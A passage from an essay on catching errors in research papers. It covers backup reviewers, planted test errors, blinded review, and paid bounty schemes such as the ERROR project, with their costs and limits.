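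Each owner is also a single point of failure. If one of the four skipped their check, the others would still find 10.5 of the 20 errors in the example, more than the twelve signatories found. But a company may not want to rely on one neurologist, and it can use the stopping rule to decide where a second person is worthwhile. The subject expert misses 1.5 errors on average. If a second expert would find half of those in three hours, and each missed error would lose the company 20 hours, those three hours of review would save 15 hours of later work.

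Staff may resent planted errors as a trap, and a planted error could end up in print. Telling everyone in advance that some drafts will contain planted errors should reduce the resentment, particularly if managers use the results to judge the procedure and not to decide promotions. To keep the errors out of print, the company can plant them only in a separate review copy, transfer genuine corrections to a clean master file, and have a program search the final version for every planted phrase or number. Reviewers will still spend time on errors that were never going to be published, so the company might plant errors in only one paper in five.

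Blinded review delays discussion but does not prevent it, which answers the last objection, that useful discussion is lost. The discussion may also be less productive than it feels. In three of the experiments that Regnell and colleagues summarize, inspection meetings produced no net gain, because the errors teams discovered were roughly offset by errors that somebody had found alone but the team left off its final list. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) notes that inspectors often use the meeting to settle false alarms instead of looking for new problems. This is sensible as long as whoever dismisses a reported error writes down why and the person who reported it can object. Reviewers can also ask the authors questions at any time without seeing one another's findings.

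### Paying outsiders to find errors

Technology companies pay hackers who report security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. In February 2024 Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, and two colleagues started a similar scheme for science called ERROR, which concentrates on highly cited psychology papers. According to Nature Careers, a reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 that depends on how serious the errors are. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

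In the first review, published in May 2024, Poldrack examined a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel and checked a tenth of the studies in its literature survey. He found minor errors, including values that Wessel had copied incorrectly. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all the studies, and they found more errors but also made new ones. He calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error somewhere without catching it, and a 96% chance that the data still contained at least one error. None of the known errors changed the paper's results.

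Elson's team planned about 100 reviews in four years. In an account posted in July 2025 in Statmodeling's *The ERROR project*, he reported four, one of which had found a major error affecting a core conclusion. At that pace, 100 would take almost 30 years, although a dozen others were already under way in mid-2024. Four papers are too few to estimate an error rate. Authors also have to consent, and by August 2024 only 17 had done so for 134 selected papers. Those who agree may be unusually careful, so the error rate among the rest could be higher.

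A company checking its own paper has fewer obstacles because it already has the data and code, and it can hire the outsider before publication, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If the check waits until after publication, other work may already rely on the errors. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes an initiative that audits published trials. Its first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity, and by then 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews had cited the flawed trials.

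Merely inviting corrections may not bring in many. Ruben Arslan, one of ERROR's founders, had earlier put an anonymous form online for reporting errors in his work. He writes in *Bug Bounty Program* that it produced one submission, though a good one that led to a published correction. He then decided to offer money.

A bounty can attract too many reports as well as too few. NodeBB, which makes software for online forums, has paid between $64 and $512 for security flaws since 2017. *Updates to NodeBB's Bug Bounty Program* (julian, 2026) reports a large increase in submissions from people who use language models and can't defend their claims. Somebody has to read them all, which raises F in the stopping rule. A developer that offers a bounty for errors in its papers could limit the problem by paying only for confirmed errors and requiring every report to state the page, the correct value and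 the evidence for it.
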